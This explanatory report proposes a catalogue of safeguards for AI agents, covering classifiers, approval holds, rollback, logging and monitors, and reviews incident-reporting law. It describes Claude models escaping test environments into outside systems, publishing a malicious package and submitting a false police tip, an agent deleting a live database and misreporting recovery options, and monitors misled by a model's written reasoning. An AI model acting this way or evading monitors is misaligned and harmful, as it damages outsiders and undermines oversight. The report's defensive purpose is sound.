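People cannot approve every action, so Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier examines each proposed action and denies those that look dangerous. After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user. Anthropic tested the classifier on the incident transcripts and found that it would have denied 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run and 55% in the Opus 4.7 run, but only 7% in the internal research model's run, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary security exercise. Anthropic concluded that auto mode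 would have caught two of the three incidents.

The rule about three denials in a row makes the third case worse. If denials fell at random, an agent with a 66% denial rate would have three in a row starting at 29% of its actions. At 7%, this would happen about once in 2,900 actions, and the research model's run had only about 1,300. A limit on total denials would have worked better here, because 7% of 1,300 actions is about 90 denials. The operator would have to set the limit high enough to avoid false alarms, since an agent doing nothing wrong could also collect a few dozen denials in a long session.

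An agent also needs a way to abandon a task. The early Opus 4.6 model tried to give up as soon as it found that its target was unreachable, but a misconfiguration made the command fail. It tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic then tested a working exit on the internal research model. New instructions told the model it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. In every replay, it gave up within four turns of finding that its target was down. When Anthropic replayed from a later point, where the model was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

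The shop could give its agent a command that returns a task to staff, and test before each run that the command works. This is one of the easiest safeguards in the set to add.

### Backups and rollback

With only a nightly backup, the shop could lose a day of orders. Many databases therefore also keep a log of every change. To undo a deletion at 14:05, the operator loads the last full copy and replays the log up to 14:04. Orders that arrived after the deletion must be handled separately, since restoring the earlier state would remove them too.

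Lemkin's recovery is good evidence that rollback can work in a real incident. It also shows that users should not have to rely on the agent to learn whether rollback is available, since a customer who believed the agent's reply might have given up on the data. The restore button and the list of available copies should be in a part of the product that the agent does not control.

Rollback cannot undo effects outside the operator's system. The public registry removed Mythos 5's package within about an hour, but by then 15 systems had run it. Actions that publish, send or submit something to outsiders therefore need confirmation even when the operator has backups.

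### Logging, alerts and the false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that the model filled out the form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators.

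Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the submission. Anthropic seems to have been unaware of the tip for most of that time, since *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that the company took over two months to discover it.

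The delay shows why detection needs its own entry in a catalogue. Anthropic had stored transcripts and found most of the October cases when it reviewed them. But until a person or a program reads a transcript, the operator cannot withdraw a false tip, warn the people affected or stop the agent from doing the same thing on another site. If the form's spam filter had missed the tip, detectives could have spent weeks on it.

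An operator also cannot count on outsiders to notice what an agent does in their systems. When Anthropic contacted the organisations whose systems Claude had entered, the two it could initially reach had not detected the activity.

A useful log records each action as it happens, with the time, the login, the tool, the destination and the data sent. The agent should be able to add to the log but not edit it. Investigators also need context, and Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of changes to permissions and task instructions, as well as approvals and known risks. They note that logging user data raises privacy concerns, so a shop would have to restrict who can read the log and decide how long to keep it.

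Simple rules can turn some of these records into alerts. A rule that flagged every form sent to an outside site would have caught the police tip within seconds, without checking whether the text was true. For each incident in a catalogue, operators could also record the time from the action to its detection, which shows how well the monitoring works, and the time from detection to notifying those affected, which shows how quickly staff respond.

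According to Anthropic, its new monitor uses a classifier to check for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The evidence for this monitor is promising but limited. Anthropic reports that its live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the cybersecurity incidents, but gives no rate. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that new tooling also blocked every case in the October report. Both tests used failures that the company already knew about. New kinds of failure would be a harder test, and operators would also need to know how often the monitor blocks legitimate work. Anthropic has sensibly cut live internet access from its internal evaluations until it confirms that the tooling is reliable.

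Monitors that read transcripts afterwards have a different weakness, which is that the model's written reasoning can mislead them. Anthropic ran one on the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. This was a common-cause failure, since the same biased reasoning undermined both the model's own caution and the monitor.

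Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve this. The monitor flagged the internal research model's incident only because the model had written that it was causing harm, and it flagged nothing when it saw the actions alone. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run flags a problem.

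## What a first list should contain

The seven cases start from different kinds of evidence, which largely determines the safeguards they produce. A list drawn only from the agent incidents would contain plenty about permissions and nothing about training data, while one drawn only from Manheim's essay would have almost the opposite gap.

| Case | Source of evidence | Unit recorded | Found well | Missed |
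|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim's initial list | Known failures of language models, and practice in high-reliability industries | A type of measure | Measures that change the model or its text | Limits on tools and permissions |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Press reports and experts' inferences | A label for a goal, method or likely cause | Earlier failures of similar systems | Safeguards, and causes visible only to the developer |
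| Hazard analysis | A description of one system | An unsafe command or a combination of faults | Failures that have not happened yet | Whatever the description leaves out |
| MIT mitigation taxonomy | Thirteen published frameworks | A recommended measure | The range of measures people have thought of | Whether a measure works, and often which failure it is for |
| AI Risk Response Taxonomy | One press article per incident entry | A set of labels for the reported responses | Lawsuits, restrictions and denials | Repairs that companies make in private |
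| MITRE ATLAS | Experiments, exercises and real attacks | An attack technique with its mitigations | Links from attacks to defences | Failures without an attacker |
| Agent incidents | Developers' logs and replays, and a customer's account | One incident, step by step | Causes, and the point where a safeguard was missing | Incidents that nobody publishes |

The cases agree most clearly on least privilege, or limiting what a system can do. Hazard analysis, ATLAS and the agent incidents all lead to it. An imagined loss, a demonstrated attack and a real deletion are quite different kinds of evidence, so this agreement is stronger support than if several frameworks had repeated one another's advice. Five of the cases also include some way to stop a system or undo its actions.

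They also all give little evidence of whether the measures work. Most of the useful measurements come from experiments on single measures and from Anthropic's replays of its own incidents.

### Technical and organisational measures

The cases differ most on whether technical safeguards can have their own list. Manheim puts technical measures under a separate heading. Pittaras and McGregor label only technical causes, although they accept that safe design also needs organisational processes and planned to add other perspectives later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, also covers technical safeguards and risk management practices in separate sections.

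In practice, it is hard to separate technical safeguards from management practices consistently. That report classes access control and continuous monitoring as management practices, but human oversight and monitors of users' behaviour as technical safeguards. Manheim's automatic shutdown and many of the measures in MIT's operational category are similarly misplaced.

Technical safeguards are hard to list separately from managerial ones because, as Popchanovska and colleagues point out, a single decision can belong in several categories, for example as both a restriction on the software and a promise by management. In one of their worked examples, which receives three labels, a regulator's order leads a company to stop offering its model for a high-risk use in one country and to rewrite its usage policy. Leveson's account of accidents gives a more fundamental reason against separation, because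 it places the manager who sets an alarm's threshold in the same control structure as the alarm. A list without the manager therefore omits a likely reason for the alarm to stop working.

These are good reasons not to judge a technical safeguard in isolation, but a list can still include it. When the company withdraws from that use, the software that refuses such requests can have an entry, and the policy can go elsewhere. The entry then has to name the people the software depends on. This solution leaves out measures with no software component, such as consulting residents before a city installs gunfire detectors, so those need a companion list.

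### A first list

The table below draws on all seven cases and groups safeguards by where they act. The evidence has four rough grades. "By design" means the effect follows from how the safeguard works, if it is set up correctly. "Tested" means somebody has measured the effect, and "used" means the safeguard has worked in a real incident. "Proposed" means neither has happened in the cases covered here.

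| Where it acts | Safeguard | Failure addressed | Function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filtering out a dangerous subject | The model supplies dangerous knowledge | Prevents | Tested |
| Model | Unlearning, such as circuit breaking | A finished model supplies such knowledge | Prevents | Tested, but can wear off |
| Model | Training on human feedback | Unwanted replies | Prevents | Tested |
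| Inputs and outputs | Classifier for prompts and replies | A user gets forbidden content | Prevents | Tested |
| Inputs and outputs | Comparing replies with written policy | A chatbot invents a rule | Prevents | Proposed |
| Permissions and environment | Least privilege | The system misuses access it does not need | Prevents | By design |
| Permissions and environment | Separate test and live environments | An agent changes live data during development | Prevents | By design |
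| Permissions and environment | Network isolation | An agent reaches outsiders' systems | Contains | By design, but models have escaped |
| Permissions and environment | Approval hold on irreversible actions | A mistaken or malicious command | Prevents | By design, if reviewers pay attention |
| Permissions and environment | Cap on the size or number of actions | A large loss from any cause | Contains | By design |
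| Permissions and environment | Checks before a run | Open networks and impossible tasks | Detects | Proposed |
| Monitoring | Log that the agent cannot edit | The agent reports its work wrongly | Detects | Proposed |
| Monitoring | Alerts on unusual numbers of actions | Repeated errors or misuse | Detects | Proposed |
| Monitoring | Live monitor that blocks actions | Escapes and dangerous commands | Detects and prevents | Tested on known cases |
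| Interruption and recovery | Stop button that cancels queued commands | An agent carries on after an order to stop | Contains | By design |
| Interruption and recovery | Command for giving up a task | An agent looks for a way around an impossible task | Prevents | Tested |
| Interruption and recovery | Shutdown or withdrawal of a feature | Continuing harm with an unknown cause | Contains | Used |
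| Interruption and recovery | Soft deletion, backups and rollback | Lost data | Reverses | Used |

Only the last entry reverses anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists 17 technical safeguards in a table, and none of them does this. Six make the model safer, seven monitor or control a system in use, and four, such as watermarks, help people trace models and AI-generated content. The lack of recovery measures makes some sense if the main worry is misuse, since nobody can take back instructions for a weapon once a model has given them, but it would be a serious omission for an agent that can write to a database.

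The list above omits watermarks because they mainly help outsiders recognise content after it has left the system. It also omits red-teaming and hazard analysis because they find places where a safeguard is needed but don't block anything.

### What an entry should record

Readers can browse a list with one line per safeguard, but they need a full entry to decide whether to install one. A full entry needs seven fields, shown here for the approval hold.

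| Field | What it records | Entry for the approval hold |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How the measure works | The payment or database software queues large refunds and permanent deletions until a person approves them through a channel the agent cannot use |
| Failure addressed | The failure modes it is meant for | The agent misreads a task, or obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message, and attempts something irreversible |
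| Function | Prevents, detects, contains or reverses | Prevents |
| Strength of evidence | A grade, the reason for it, and a test to repeat | By design for the hold, weak for the reviewer. Test: order the deletion of a dummy record and confirm that it stays in the queue |
| Conditions | What has to be true for it to work | Every route to the action passes through the hold. The agent cannot change the setting. The reviewer sees the affected records, not only the agent's summary, and has time to read them |
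| Side effects | Costs and new risks | Refunds take longer. Too many requests teach reviewers to approve without reading |
| Source | The incident or failure model behind the entry | Replit's deletion of a live database in July 2025, the hazard analysis of the shop's agent, and the ATLAS entry on human approval |

The evidence field grades the hold and the reviewer separately because a single grade would hide which of the two is weaker. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who oversee AI systems often trust them more than is warranted.

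The value of a safeguard can depend heavily on the conditions in which it is used. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 fixed text-matching rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One judge often referred cases to a human reviewer. If a referral counts as a catch, that judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions and was the most accurate of the four. If it counts as a miss, the judge missed 9.8%, which was ordinary. The judge's entry should state that the 1.4% figure assumes someone reviews the referrals, because a company where nobody does might otherwise buy the judge based on that figure.

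### Finding the gaps

A matrix of failures against safeguards shows where a system is exposed. Suppose the online shop has installed six measures: a filter that blocks replies containing other customers' details, least privilege, an approval hold on deletions and on refunds above $200, network isolation, alerts on unusual numbers of refunds or account changes, and backups under a separate login.

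| Failure | Reply filter | Least privilege | Approval hold | Network isolation | Alerts | Backups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes active customers' records | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| The chatbot reveals another customer's address | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| A hidden instruction triggers a large refund | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | 2 |
| The agent enters another company's system | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | 1 |
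| The agent switches off the approval hold | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| The chatbot invents a refund policy | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| The agent wrongly reports that a task is finished | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Approvals take so long that staff stop answering the phone | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

Coverage is five out of eight failures, and only three have more than one safeguard.

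The list can fill some of the gaps. Comparing replies with the written policy would catch invented refunds, and a log that the agent can't edit would expose false reports. A live monitor would back up the network isolation, which matters because OpenAI's models once got out of a sealed environment. An alert whenever anyone changes the approval setting would add a second safeguard there. The list has no entry for the unanswered phone. Like the harm from Chicago's gunfire detectors, it will probably come to light only if a manager looks for it.

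Each "Yes" is a judgement, and a short reason beside it would make it easier to challenge. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) built a larger matrix that checks seven techniques for making AI act as people intend against seven conditions that could defeat them. They warn in the text that one technique, iterated amplification, may be prone to deception and to collusion between models, but in the table they mark it as prone to neither. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and readers can see the mismatch only because they wrote down their reasons.

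The totals are also correct only if safeguards fail independently. In the row about hidden instructions, the same engineer may approve the refunds and read the alerts. An engineer with four hundred approvals to get through will probably miss the alert as well as the bad refund.

### When safeguards fail together

If three checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same action once in 1,000 times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). They miss together more often if a fifth of each check's misses come from a cause that defeats all three. In the shop, for example, a faulty import might mark active customers as inactive. The agent, a second model that checks its work, and the engineer would all read the same wrong field and agree on the deletion.

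Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor, β. For n checks with the same miss rate p, the share of dangerous actions that gets past all of them is roughly

P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the shared cause alone lets through 2%, however many checks there are.

| Number of checks | No shared misses | A fifth of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
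| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

Three checks let through about 2% instead of 0.1%, and a fourth barely helps. Halving the shared fraction would lower the rate for three checks to about 1.07%. The shop would therefore gain much more from giving the engineer an independent record of recent orders than from buying another model to read the faulty field.

Recommendations for layered safeguards rarely include such a calculation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says independent layers should offer much stronger protection than any single one. It reports that developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with filters and monitors, and that attackers given ten attempts still succeeded fairly often against models released up to August 2025,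 although less often than before. None of this establishes how independent the layers are.

Yang measured it. The fixed rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%, so independent errors would have let 1.4% past both. The actual figure was 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% should have let through 1.1% together, but they let through 5.2%, about what the formula gives if nearly half of each judge's misses are shared. (These figures count a referral to a human as a catch.)

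Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

Here P is the share that gets past the whole set, and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The two judges count as ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers, while the rules with one judge count as about 2.1. The shop's three checks, with a fifth of their misses shared, count as about 1.7.

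A check's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how much it added to other checks. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through, because the judges already caught those cases. A crude blocklist that missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself still caught a few new ones. These results are a strong argument for testing safeguards in combination before adding another.

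A page of fixed rules can't be assumed to be enough. In one of Yang's three collections of actions, which covered areas the rules were not written for, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous cases. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the checks either, and an attacker who knows the rules can look for a command that gets past both the rules and the judges. Yang found no link between the rules' errors and the judges', but does not claim that they err independently, because there were too few joint misses to rule out a link.

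Dung and Mai reach a similar conclusion by reasoning alone. Training on human feedback, training on another model's feedback, and training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision are all fairly cheap, but the same five of their seven failure conditions could defeat all three, including a model pretending to share its developers' goals. They argue for research on techniques that fail under different conditions, even if each is less reliable. Arithmetic supports this: if one check misses 10%, adding another that misses 10% but shares half its misses leaves about 5.3%, whereas adding an unrelated check that misses 30% leaves 3%.

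Better models may not solve the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models grow more capable, and that models used as judges favour models that resemble them. Two AI-based checks can still complement each other, as Anthropic's linear probe and classifier did, but this seems to depend on whether they look at different evidence. Controls outside the AI system can help for the same reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions restrictions on the materials needed for a biological attack, and a prompt that gets past a chatbot's filter won't get the user past a supplier's identity check.

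### Frequency or severity

A shop can't install eighteen safeguards at once, so the order of the list matters. Starting with the most frequent failures is practical because they affect the most customers and the shop can see within weeks whether a safeguard is reducing them. If the shop starts with the worst imaginable loss, it may spend its budget on something that never happens.

Public incident counts are a poor measure of how often failures happen, and rare failures can cause most of the losses. Suppose a shop's chatbot invents a refund 200 times a year at $30 each, which costs $6,000. If the shop would lose its customer database once in 50 years, at a cost of $2 million, that loss averages $40,000 a year. If it would happen once in 500 years, the average is $4,000, which is less than the cost of the refunds. Nobody knows which rate is right or can work it out from a public archive of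 incidents.

Some AI developers use risk matrices, which rank risks by likelihood and impact together. This requires estimates of both, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers do not yet know how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks.

It seems better to sort failures into a few bands of severity first and use frequency only within each band. The top band would hold losses that the victims or the operator could not recover from. Sorting this way takes a much rougher judgement than estimating a probability, and people can usually agree that losing every customer record is worse than paying some undeserved refunds. Severity has to include harm to outsiders, since the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published did its damage on other people's machines. Measures that are very easy to add can come first regardless of band, so a command for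 giving up an impossible task is worth adding on the first day.

### The risk of box-ticking

Publishing a list this early could do harm. A company may install the weakest version of each safeguard, declare itself covered and stop looking for failures that the list omits. Manheim notes of his own proposals that it is far easier to claim to have a process than to have a robust one. Auditors could make the problem worse by checking only that a measure is present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that best practices for technical safeguards are not yet established, so a regulator who turned a first list into law might require measures that later tests show to be weak.

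A vague duty is even easier to satisfy without a list, though. Saeri and colleagues suggest that regulators could use their taxonomy to turn an obligation such as "implement appropriate risk controls" into measurable criteria. Small operators also gain the most from a list, because they rarely have the staff for a hazard analysis and would otherwise learn that they need separate logins only after an agent had wiped their data.

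The case for publishing early is stronger, provided that each entry requires a test result instead of a yes. "When did you last order a dummy deletion, and did it stay in the queue?" is harder to answer falsely than "Do you have an approval hold?", and the test takes a few minutes. For a classifier, the equivalent is its miss rate alongside the other checks in use, with the date and model version. A company could still give false answers, but it would have to invent a test that an auditor could ask to repeat.

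## Extending and revising a catalogue

The first list has eighteen safeguards in six groups. Anyone who extends it will keep finding measures that nearly fit an existing group, and will need a rule for when to add a new one and when to stop. Taxonomies often lack such a rule. In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in computing and business, and judged that nearly a third had relied on intuition.

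### When to stop adding categories

In their own method, researchers first decide who will use the taxonomy and for what, then reject any category that doesn't serve that use. A taxonomy for operators choosing safeguards, for example, would classify measures by how they limit a failure rather than by what kind of organisation proposed them.

The researchers then work in rounds. In each round, they either sort a batch of real examples and look for categories, or derive categories from theory and look for examples. In a demonstration, Nickerson and colleagues sorted three uses of mobile phones (calls, messages and television) by whether the user interacts in real time and whether information flows both ways. That round produced two new dimensions, so the method required another round.

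A dimension is a question about every object, and a characteristic is one of its possible answers. Each object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension. The first list breaks this rule because its live monitor "detects and prevents". Researchers could divide the monitor into an alarm and a block, but a yes-or-no column for each function would be better, since many safeguards have more than one function.

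The method also has eight objective ending conditions. The first list fails or hasn't yet faced about half of them:

| Objective condition | First list |
|---|---|
| Researchers have examined all objects or a representative sample | Not met, because nobody chose the seven cases as a sample |
| The last round merged or split no objects | Not met if the monitor becomes two entries |
| Every characteristic has at least one object | Met |
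| The last round added no dimensions or characteristics | Not met, because the only round so far created them all |
| The last round merged or split no dimensions or characteristics | Untested until a second round |
| No dimension repeats another | Met |
| No characteristic repeats another in its dimension | Met |
| No combination of characteristics appears twice | Met |

The five remaining conditions are subjective. The taxonomy should be concise, with perhaps five to nine dimensions, but robust enough to separate objects that differ in important ways. It should also be comprehensive, easy to extend, and explanatory, meaning that readers can learn something useful from an object's place in it. For example, readers who see that a safeguard "contains" a failure know that it acts after something has gone wrong.

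Under the third objective condition, Nickerson and colleagues would remove a characteristic that no object has. This is sensible for types of safeguard. For types of failure, it would delete every failure that hazard analysis predicts but nobody has yet recorded, so those rows should stay in the catalogue even when they are empty.

Meeting all the conditions shows that the categories are stable, but not that they are useful. Nickerson and colleagues concede that the only sure test of usefulness may be whether people keep using the taxonomy.

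### Testing on new incidents

A catalogue will usually fit the incidents its builders used, so they should set other incidents aside before they start and test the catalogue on those. The blind comparison by Popchanovska and colleagues tested how consistent the labels were, not how well they covered new incidents.

Dividing the incidents by date is better than dividing them at random, which could easily put one record of the Air Canada case in the set used to build the catalogue and a duplicate in the test set. A team could build the catalogue from incidents up to the end of 2025 and test it on those from 2026. Two people would separately match each incident to a failure and then to a safeguard, noting any that fit nowhere, fit in several places, or have no safeguard likely to have helped.

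A small test can expose large gaps in a catalogue but can't rule out small ones. Suppose all 100 test incidents fit the catalogue. If 3% of all incidents did not fit, a random sample of 100 would still contain no misfits about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). The team can therefore be reasonably confident only that the true share of misfits is below about 3%. If they then use those 100 incidents to revise the catalogue, they need new ones for the next test.

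### Changing the entries

The results should lead to four kinds of change:

| Change | Reason | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Measures in one entry perform differently in tests | A new unlearning method survives harmless retraining, while circuit breaking does not |
| Merge | Reviewers can't tell two entries apart, and the same test suits both | Separate environments become part of least privilege |
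| Add | A failure has no safeguard, and somebody can describe one that would work | An alert on callers' waiting times, for the shop whose staff stop answering the phone |
| Retire | The safeguard no longer works, or the component it protected has gone | A filter that a widely known wording defeats |

One severe incident is enough reason to add an entry, but merging entries requires more evidence because it discards a distinction that someone once thought worth making.

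Inactivity is a poor reason to retire a safeguard. An emergency stop that nobody has used in three years may still work, and removing an alert because it never catches anything is part of the drift that Carlucci and colleagues predict in AI companies. The decision should depend on the test. A retired entry should keep its number and include the retirement date, the reason and any replacement, so that readers can still look up references in old records and nobody proposes the same measure again as new.

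### Versions and mappings

Each of these changes makes the catalogue more accurate but makes its history harder to follow. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, since categories have to keep up with the technology but continual revision disrupts comparisons over time.

Numbered versions help if each one comes with a mapping, a table that links every old category to its successors. Splits and merges are easy to map. If "wrong answer" is split into "invented answer" and "outdated answer", researchers can add the two new counts to get a figure comparable with the old one. After a merge, they can add the old counts instead.

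A moved boundary between categories is harder to handle. Suppose 2,000 old records are under "unsafe output", and the new version moves cases in which an agent took an action to "unauthorised action". The team can't calculate from the old totals how many records belong there, but it could relabel a random 200 of them. If 70 of those move, the estimate for the whole category is 700, with a margin of about 130 either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a real rise from one that the new label created, unless the rise is small.

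MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, which suits defenders who need to know about the latest attacks. A catalogue could do the same and keep its counts stable by basing them on one frozen edition a year.

### Why incident counts are not enough

Even when categories stay the same, incident counts alone don't show whether a safeguard works. Suppose a company supplies refund chatbots to many shops and starts holding refunds for approval at the beginning of the second year. Recorded wrongful refunds rise from 200 in the first year to 400 in the second, but conversations rise from 10 million to 40 million, so the rate per conversation halves.

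The lower rate is not conclusive either. Most of the new conversations might be about opening hours, where the chatbot has no opportunity to pay anyone. Suppose refund requests rose only from 2 million to 2.5 million, and the shops used to notice half of all wrongful refunds but now notice them all because of new alerts.

| Measure | Before | After | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded wrongful refunds | 200 | 400 | Worse |
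| Recorded refunds per million conversations | 20 | 10 | Better |
| Recorded refunds per million refund requests | 100 | 160 | Worse |
| All wrongful refunds per million refund requests | 200 | 160 | Somewhat better |

The last row is the fairest, but a public archive of incidents could not supply it. It requires exposure data, meaning the number of times this failure could have happened, and an estimate of how many failures go unnoticed. The company could get the estimate by auditing a random sample of refunds. Aviation has an estimate of this kind. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes a study which estimated that the US regulator's systems captured 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife.

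Recurrence data would show how the remaining failures happen. If 380 of the 400 refunds were below the $200 threshold, they never reached the hold, and the company should lower the threshold or cap the daily total. If they passed through the hold instead, the reviewers are probably approving without reading. When time to detection falls from three weeks to an hour, the company can recover more of the money, and it should expect its recorded count of failures to rise for a while.

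Even these data would not rule out the explanation that the company installed a better model in the same year. The company could settle this by switching on the hold in a randomly chosen half of the shops first, then comparing the two halves while both use the same model.

### The aviation precedent

American aviation has already gone through the whole cycle of analysing accidents, choosing measures and checking the results. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry formed the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. CAST aimed to cut the US fatal accident rate by 80% by 2007.

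The aviation safety analysis started with deaths in airline accidents, which killed 7,484 people worldwide between 1987 and 1996. Two types of accident caused 62% of the deaths: flying a working aircraft into the ground, and losing control in flight. Groups of 45 to 50 specialists reconstructed accidents step by step. They identified over 450 contributing factors and proposed more than 900 interventions.

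CAST then analysed how effective the proposals would be, alone and together, and produced a plan of 70 prioritised measures. The measures included cockpit warnings of high ground, pilot training and maintenance procedures. Slides published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, show that the team also compared the cost of measures with the reduction in risk. An overview with data to 2007 lists 47 of the 70 as complete. A separate group tracked the results and looked for new risks.

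The five-year average rate of fatal accidents per 10 million departures fell by 82% between 1996 and 2007. The team's measures account for only part of this fall. NHTSA (2016) reports a similar fall of 83% in fatality risk between 1998 and 2008, and attributes it to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

The most useful lesson from aviation for an AI catalogue is to keep the long list of proposals separate from the short list that people have scored and agreed to install. In several other ways, the comparison with aviation fails. Airlines measure exposure in departures, but AI companies share no common unit, and one unit could hardly suit both a refund chatbot and a coding agent. A five-year average is reasonable for aircraft that fly for decades, but it would mix several generations of AI models. Specialists at the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) had detailed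 accident sequences, whereas most analysts of AI incidents have news stories. Sabotage and hijacking caused only about 12% of the deaths in CAST's figures, so most of its measures did not have to withstand an opponent who studies them and adapts.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) brought together manufacturers, airlines, pilots' unions and regulators, whereas most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. The companies that know what went wrong in an AI incident have no role in the database comparable to that of manufacturers and airlines in CAST.

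### Legal duties to report

New laws may supply some of the missing records. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report such incidents to national authorities.

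The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives "indirectly" a fairly broad meaning, which includes, for example, harm a doctor causes a patient after an AI system misreads a scan. Providers must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. These requirements could produce much better evidence than a press report that a company has "updated" its system.

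The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A bank that immediately retrains a faulty credit model could destroy evidence, so it should first save the old version and its logs and report the incident. The draft makes early reporting easier by allowing the initial report to be incomplete.

The duty, set out in Article 73, began to apply in August 2026, a date that later amendments left unchanged, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. But those amendments, which the European Union adopted in July 2026 as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety law. Until then, Article 73 probably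 has little practical effect. Even afterwards, the Act will cover most older high-risk systems only if their designs change significantly.

A separate duty in Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

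California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, each of which counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

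New York's RAISE Act originally set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Its final version adopts California's definition instead.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Formally applies, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
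| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

None of these laws would cover the online shop's refund chatbot, because it is neither a high-risk system nor a frontier model. The state laws would also not cover many serious failures at large developers. Nobody was killed or injured when Claude models entered outside companies' systems, so those incidents would count only as deception of the developer or as harm from a catastrophic risk.

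Near misses are the largest omission. The European duty to report applies only when harm has actually occurred, and the Commission's draft notes that the Act creates no duty to report an ordinary "incident". California's deception clause, which New York shares, is the one clear exception because it requires increased risk but no injury.

Mandatory incident reports leave out many cases in which a safeguard worked. Suppose an agent at a hospital deletes patient records. The Commission's draft counts lost records as an irreversible disruption if nobody can reliably restore them, so the hospital's supplier may have to report within two days if the backup fails. When the backup works, the event probably falls outside that category, and researchers lose good evidence for backups.

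Extending the legal reporting duty to every near miss would overwhelm the authorities, and companies that fear fines have reason to describe their mistakes as vaguely as possible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers and describes voluntary reports as an important source for CAST. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

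Operators can start without a catalogue by recording near misses. For example, if a shop holds database deletions for approval, each mistaken deletion that a reviewer refuses is a near miss. The database software can record the time, the command and the reviewer's reason for refusing it.
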